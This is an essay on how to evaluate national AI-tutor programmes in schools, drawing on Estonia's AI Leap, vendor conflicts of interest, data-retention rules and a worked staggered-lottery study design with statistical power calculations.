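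Estonian officials have reasons to be careful, and the country's data regulator enforces its deadlines for destroying data. In December 2025 the regulator told the education ministry that the ministry had not confirmed the destruction of data from earlier studies (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, *Nõudekiri*, 2025). The deadline for one of these, a survey of university students, had passed in June. The regulator had let the ministry use people's data without their consent, partly on condition that the ministry later showed it had destroyed the data. That is a reasonable safeguard for a one-off survey, but for a study of effects that may take decades to appear, it would be better to ask for consent to long-term storage at the start.

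At the Academy's meeting in October 2025, participants warned that the conversations might be deleted even sooner, before anyone had saved them. AI Leap had limited capacity and did not treat data collection as its first priority. The regulator held that third parties, such as the national scientific computing centre, should not store the data, and nobody had settled who was legally responsible for them. The Academy's commission recommended collecting, storing and analysing the data in Estonia. It also concluded that sharing them with foreign partners such as Stanford would need clear legal rules.

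Parents have good reason to want some of this material deleted. A teenager's conversations with a tutor can contain family problems or signs of illness, and pupils may write less honestly if they know researchers will keep every word for twenty years. A long follow-up mostly needs test scores, school, start date and hours of use, which are much less sensitive. A ministry could keep those records and delete the conversations after a few years, once researchers have extracted the measures they want.

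### The vendor's place in the evaluation

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a report on its work with schools in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which it announced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), 79 percent of the 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 surveyed in ten European countries had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47 percent had received guidance on how to use it. The report also includes the poor ratings Estonian pupils gave Iti.

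OpenAI warns in the report that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. The report has no results on learning, and most of its figures on teachers are self-reported. Still, because OpenAI is itself a supplier, ministries can quote this recommendation when negotiating with it.

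OpenAI's arrangements in Estonia fall well short of that standard. It supplies the model behind the pupils' app, is a partner in the impact study, and helped to develop a set of measures that the researchers are testing. Its programme for countries includes national studies of how AI supports learning, which it says can also inform "future technology design." The company therefore benefits from the studies whatever they find. This is not improper, but it gives OpenAI a reason to prefer questions about how to improve the product over the question of whether pupils need it.

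The University of Tartu has a similar conflict of interest, because it helped to build Iti and is also measuring whether Iti works. The same university produced the risk assessment, which AI Leap's own foundation commissioned. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* describes the assessment as independent. It nevertheless lists 12 risks, including that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with Estonia's, and that the provider may raise its prices. In a country of 1.4 million people, it would be hard to find experts on AI in schools who had no connection to the programme. Aru's frank account to the Academy suggests that the researchers aren't hiding the study's weaknesses.

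Vendors can run useful trials of their own products. After the trial in Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind (2026) released the study's protocols and teacher training guide so that others can run similar programmes. Outsiders could therefore repeat the trial to check Google's results. But a vendor can choose not to run a five-year trial that might show its tutor causing harm, and it seems to have little reason to run one.

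The evaluators' independence therefore depends mainly on who can block their work. At a minimum, they should not have helped to design the tutor, and neither the supplier nor the body that runs the rollout should fund them. They should publish their plan before the first school starts, including exactly what the lottery assigns, and be free to publish the results without approval from the ministry or the supplier. The supplier could still read a draft and point out factual errors, and it would have to tell the evaluators whenever it changed the model.

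A government has the most bargaining power before it signs the supplier's contract, so that is the place to secure what researchers need. Estonia's agreement protects privacy by barring the companies from training their models on pupils' data and requiring them to store that data in agreed data centres, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. A contract could also require the supplier to hand over usage records in a form researchers can read, and to keep an old version of the tutor running for the length of a trial.

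Participants in the Academy commission's discussion also proposed that the ministry run competitions in which research groups bid to measure AI Leap's effects. Until then, this research had depended mainly on the interests of individual scientists, with some funding from the programme's own foundation. Under the proposal, a group with no part in building Iti could win the work, including one from abroad, provided that Estonian law let it see the data.

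## A worked design for a national rollout

Suppose a ministry accepts these conditions. It hires evaluators who had no part in building the tutor, asks parents for consent to keep test results for decades, and settles the study plan before signing the supplier's contract. In this invented example, the country has 400 upper secondary schools, which pupils enter at about 16 and leave three years later, and it can afford to introduce the tutor in 100 schools a year from September 2027.

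### Four waves and one class of pupils

In spring 2027 every school gets devices and teacher training, including those that will wait until 2030 for the tutor. Researchers sort the schools into 100 sets of four with similar locations, sizes and past exam results. Each August from 2027 to 2029, they draw lots within each set to choose which of the waiting schools starts using the tutor that September. The last 100 schools start in September 2030.

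Drawing one wave at a time gives most schools only weeks' notice of their date, so they have little time to change their plans. Bartos and colleagues used a computer draw with a recorded seed, the number that determines the result. If the ministry did the same, anyone could rerun the draw and check that no official had moved a school. The first draw should come after pupils have accepted their places, so that keen families can't choose a school for its tutor.

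The study follows the pupils who enter grade 10 in September 2027. The table shows how many years they have had the tutor at each test.

| Test | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring 2028 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring 2029 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring 2030 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Wave 4's pupils leave in summer 2030, a few weeks before their schools get the tutor. The same comparison isn't possible with later classes, because pupils who enter in 2028 will have at least one year with the tutor wherever they go to school.

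### Tests, versions and records

In each school, 60 of these pupils sit an unassisted test of mathematics, reading and argument before anyone opens an account. Testing first avoids a problem Oreopoulos and Low found in Tennessee, where some pupils had begun practising on the platform before their first baseline test, which would tend to hide part of any gain. The same 24,000 pupils then take a new version of the test every spring until 2030 and report which AI tools they use and for what.

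In spring 2029, researchers add two steps in 100 schools, half from wave 1 and half still waiting for the tutor. First, another 30 pupils in each school take the test with an AI assistant that gets some answers wrong, which completes the crossed test. Then everyone tested in these schools works without AI for a month and takes another version of the test. Researchers do this while the pupils are in grade 11 because it would be hard to persuade them to give up the tutor a year later, just before their leaving exams.

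Another lottery picks 40 of the 100 wave 1 schools to keep the 2027 version of the tutor until summer 2030, while the other 60 get every update. The contract must require the supplier to keep the old version running. The national statistics office holds the list that links test results to names, so researchers can later add university and employment records.

| Question | Comparison | When the evidence arrives |
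|---|---|---|
| What does one year with the tutor do to unassisted scores? | Wave 1 against the 300 waiting schools | Spring 2028 |
| What do two years do? | Wave 1 against the 200 waiting schools | Spring 2029 |
| Have pupils become dependent? | Wave 1 against waiting schools, before and after a month without AI | Spring 2029 |
| Do pupils notice the AI's mistakes? | Wave 1 against waiting schools, on planted right and wrong answers | Spring 2029 |
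| Did updates change the effect? | The 40 schools with the old version against the other 60 in wave 1 | The spring after the first big update |
| What do three years do? | Wave 1 against wave 4 | Spring 2030 |
| Have pupils lost skills they had at 16? | Wave 1 against wave 4, among pupils who had the skill in 2027 | Spring 2030 |
| Does the tutor affect university and work? | Wave 1's 2030 leavers against wave 4's | University entry from autumn 2030, earnings at age 30 in about 2041 |

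The ministry should name one of these outcomes as the main result in advance, because with this many, at least one is fairly likely to show a difference by chance. The obvious choice is the three-year comparison of unassisted scores.

### How small an effect could researchers detect?

Bloom, Richburg-Hayes and Black (2005), in *Using Covariates to Improve Precision*, give the standard formula for trials that randomise schools:

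smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[ ρ(1 − B) ÷ (P(1 − P)J) + (1 − ρ)(1 − W) ÷ (P(1 − P)Jn) ]

- J is the number of schools, n the number of pupils tested in each, and P the share of schools that have the tutor.
- ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools. The rest lies between pupils at the same school.
- B is the share of the variance between schools that baseline scores can predict, and W the same share within schools.
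- The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5 percent significance test, and 0.84, for 80 percent power. With 80 percent power, researchers would detect a true effect of this size four times out of five.

In spring 2029, 200 schools have the tutor and 200 don't, so P(1 − P)J is 0.5 × 0.5 × 400, or 100. If 15 percent of the variance lies between schools and there are no baseline scores, the first term under the square root is 0.15 ÷ 100, or 0.0015, and the second is 0.85 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.00014. The square root of their sum is 0.0405, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.11 SD.

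If baseline scores predict 70 percent of the variance between schools and 50 percent within them, the two parts shrink to 0.00045 and 0.00007, and the smallest detectable effect falls to 0.06 SD. The next table uses the same formula and assumptions for the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Schools | Without baseline scores | With baseline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use against none, spring 2029 | 200 against 200 | 0.11 SD | 0.06 SD |
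| One year against none, spring 2028 | 100 against 300 | 0.13 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Two years against none, spring 2029 | 100 against 200 | 0.14 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Three years against none, spring 2030 | 100 against 100 | 0.16 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Updated against old version | 60 against 40 | 0.23 SD | 0.13 SD |
| A country with 154 schools, like Estonia | 77 against 77 | 0.18 SD | 0.10 SD |

The three-year comparison matters most but uses only half the schools. If researchers put 150 schools in each of the first and last waves and 50 in each of the middle ones, they could detect a three-year effect of 0.07 SD instead of 0.09, but 50 more schools would have to wait the full three years.

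Testing more pupils in each school would barely improve precision. Doubling the number to 120 would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.064 SD (rounded to 0.06 earlier) to 0.062, while doubling the number of schools would lower it to 0.045. For the same reason, researchers could study weaker pupils with only a moderate loss of precision. The lowest-scoring quarter at baseline would be about 15 pupils per school, and researchers could detect a three-year effect of about 0.11 SD among them. The detectable effect might be slightly larger, since baseline scores predict less within such a narrow group. That estimate would directly address the concern that pupils who start behind gain least.

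Missing pupils barely reduce precision either. If a fifth of them skipped the test, the 0.064 would become 0.065. But if early and late schools lost different kinds of pupils, the resulting bias could be far larger, and the formula doesn't account for it.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

The 70 percent is plausible. Bloom and colleagues studied test records from five American school districts and found that adjusting for earlier scores cut the number of schools a trial needs to about half the original number in elementary schools, a fifth in middle schools and a tenth in high schools. The high-school figure comes from only two districts. A school's average score from previous years worked as well as its pupils' own earlier scores, and averages two or three years old still worked well. So a ministry that already has exam results could get most of this precision without a baseline test,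 but it would still need one to tell whether pupils had lost skills.

The 15 percent may be too low. *Between-School Variation in Students' Achievement, Motivation, Affect, and Learning Strategies* (Brunner, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports, from PISA data on 81 countries, that differences between schools typically accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in 15-year-olds' achievement. In mathematics the share ranged from 6 percent in Finland to 61 percent in the Netherlands. At 40 percent, with baseline scores as predictive as before, the smallest detectable effect when comparing 200 schools with 200 others rises from 0.06 to 0.10 SD. For three years of use, it rises from 0.09 to 0.14 SD. A ministry should calculate its own share from past exams before it decides how many schools to put in each wave.

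Schools differ much less in pupils' attitudes. Brunner and colleagues found that only 2 to 5 percent of the variance in most measures of motivation and learning strategies lay between schools. If that share is 4 percent, researchers could detect a shift of 0.07 SD by comparing two groups of 200 schools, even without baseline data. But these measures come from questionnaires, and a pupil who reports persevering may still skip hard questions.

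### Comparing these figures with the trials

The Tennessee programme, which combined Khan Academy practice with Khanmigo, raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. If the invented country's tutor had a true effect of 0.06 SD after one year, researchers would have about a 60 percent chance of detecting it in spring 2028. If the gain grew by the same amount each year, it would reach 0.18 SD by 2030, and they would almost certainly detect it. But if it stayed at 0.06 SD, their chance of detecting it in 2030 would be below 50 percent, because the three-year comparison uses fewer schools.

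Larger effects would show up much sooner. A loss of 0.2 SD, like the one from the open chatbot in Turkey, or a gain of 0.36 SD would be clear in the first spring. Oreopoulos and Low report that Henkel and colleagues found a gain of that size in Ghana with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp.

Low take-up makes effects harder to detect. If the offer changes AI use for only 40 percent of pupils, an average effect of 0.06 SD implies one of about 0.16 SD among those affected. That is slightly more than the 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of participation in the Tennessee programme. For the three-year comparison, the effect among these pupils is 0.23 SD. So even with 400 schools, a tutor could do moderate harm to its regular users without researchers detecting it.

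Whether the study is sensitive enough depends on what the ministry would do with the result. Dong and Maynard (2013), in *PowerUp!*, recommend deciding the smallest effect that would matter for policy and then checking that the study can detect it. They note that a cheap programme can be worthwhile even if its benefits are small. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about 15 dollars per pupil a year, so a gain of 0.03 SD might justify the money, but this study couldn't detect it. A loss of 0.05 SD a year would add up to 0.15 SD over three years, which the study could detect comfortably if between-school variance is near 15 percent.

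### Questions the design can't answer

Pupils in the waiting schools will use chatbots, so researchers can estimate the tutor's effect compared with no AI only if chatbot use varies enough between regions and the tutor works equally well everywhere.

The study also covers only pupils aged 16 to 19 and at most three years of use. In Estonia, the organisers of AI Leap are waiting for an impact study before they approach primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner. A study of teenagers who already know their fractions would be weak evidence about children who haven't learned them yet. A similar lottery among primary schools would have to make some schools wait about six years for the tutor, so that pupils who had it throughout primary school could be compared with pupils who went without it.

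Nor can researchers compare any version released after September 2030 with no tutor, since every school will have one by then.

Comparing waves also cannot reveal changes that affect every school equally. If universities stopped trusting application essays, or employers began to care less about writing, the results of all four waves would shift, and subtracting one wave's results from another's would remove that shift.

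Effects on earnings will probably be too small to detect. Labour economists roughly associate a test score 1 SD higher with 10 to 20 percent higher pay. A three-year loss of 0.09 SD would then mean 1 or 2 percent lower pay, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two groups of 100 schools. Researchers would find an effect on earnings only if the tutor changed something the tests don't measure, as may have happened with deworming in Kenya.

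### If the government refuses a national lottery

If a ministry insists on finishing the poorest regions first, it could still draw lots within each region to decide which schools start earlier. With ten regions of 40 schools, 20 schools in each region could start a year before the other 20. Pooling the regions would let researchers compare 200 early schools with 200 late ones and still detect a one-year effect of about 0.06 SD. They would lose the two-year and three-year comparisons, which were the main reason for using a national programme. Because regions would start in different years, they may also use different versions of the tutor.

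If every school already has the tutor, the ministry could randomly choose half of them for extra encouragement, such as a weekly timetabled session or a coach for teachers. Bartos and colleagues plan to use their lottery in a similar way once their late schools have the tool. But if encouragement raised the share of regular users from 30 to 45 percent, an average effect of 0.06 SD would imply an effect of about 0.43 SD on the pupils who changed their behaviour. That is larger than the effects in any of the trials above, so researchers would miss most realistic harms. The results would also apply only to pupils who respond to encouragement. A coach might also improve the teaching even if nobody opened the tutor.

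Randomly assigning tutor versions to schools keeps the full precision of comparing 200 schools with 200 others. No school has to wait, so the comparison could run for as long as the supplier supports both versions. However, there is no group without a tutor. The ministry could partly make up for this by giving one group the same practice exercises with the chat switched off, which would show what the conversation adds. Pupils in that group might take their questions to ChatGPT, though.

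A government that rejects a lottery could use a cut-off, as Romania did for its computer vouchers, and give the tutor only to schools whose published poverty score is above a fixed line. Dong and Maynard, drawing on calculations by Peter Schochet, estimate that this takes at least 2.75 times as many schools as a lottery for the same precision. A cut-off design would therefore need at least 1,100 schools to match a lottery with 400. With only 400 schools, its smallest detectable effect would be about 0.11 SD, compared with 0.06 for the lottery. The result would apply mainly to schools near the line, and it would depend on officials not bending the rule for schools they think deserve the tutor.

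A lottery within regions is probably the best of these for a government that hasn't started, especially if it can stretch the gap within each region to two years. Randomising versions makes more sense for a government that has already given the tutor to nearly every school, as Estonia's has.

### Results that would change people's minds

Before the first draw, the ministry could ask supporters of all three views to write down what they expect to see in 2030, which would make surprising results much harder to explain away.

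The case for a national lottery weakens if AI use hardly differs between the waves. Suppose that in spring 2029, 75 percent of wave 1 pupils use AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 70 percent in the waiting schools, and that both groups mostly ask it for answers. Even a carefully run lottery would then have created almost no difference in AI use to study, and the money would have been better spent on shorter trials.

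A clear gap in 2030 would count against the sceptics, who expect chatbots and constant updates to blur any effect. If wave 1 scored 0.12 SD lower than wave 4 on the unassisted test, the plausible range would run from about 0.06 to 0.18, so the harm would be detectable despite both problems. Their point about updates would also look weaker if the 40 schools with the old version did about as well as the 60 with new ones, although a difference of less than 0.13 SD could easily go undetected.

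Short trials would be misleading if the tutor's effect changed from positive to negative over time. If wave 1 were 0.05 SD ahead in 2028 but 0.10 SD behind in 2030, a short trial would have shown a small benefit from a tutor that was doing harm by the third year. To test short trials fairly, researchers could run four-week trials of the same tutor every term in the country's vocational schools, which are outside the lottery. If those trials predicted the 2030 result to within its margin of error, the case for making schools wait years would be much weaker.

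A result near zero would be the hardest to interpret. With a margin of about 0.06 SD either way, the ministry could rule out a larger average loss, but with 40 percent take-up the affected pupils might still have lost up to 0.16 SD. The interpretation would also depend heavily on how much AI pupils reported using. If wave 1 pupils had used the tutor heavily while most waiting pupils used little AI, the result would be reassuring about three years of use at that age. If the waiting pupils had been using ChatGPT during those years, it would show only that the official tutor and the chatbot had about the same effect.
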